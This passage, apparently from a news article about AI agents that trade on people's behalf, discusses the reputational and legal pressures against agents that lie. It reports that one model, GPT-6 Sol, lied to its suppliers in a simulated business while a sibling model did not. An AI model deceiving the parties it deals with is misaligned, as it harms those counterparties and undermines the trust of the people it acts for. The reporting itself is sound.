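Companies that sell shopping agents could also lose customers if their agents became known for lying, whereas competition entrants only have to win the tournament. The threat of legal action might restrain companies too, but Anthropic argues that the legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf don't exist yet.

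The rules may also matter less than the model. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol come from the same company and ran the same simulated business under the same rules, but only Sol lied to its suppliers.
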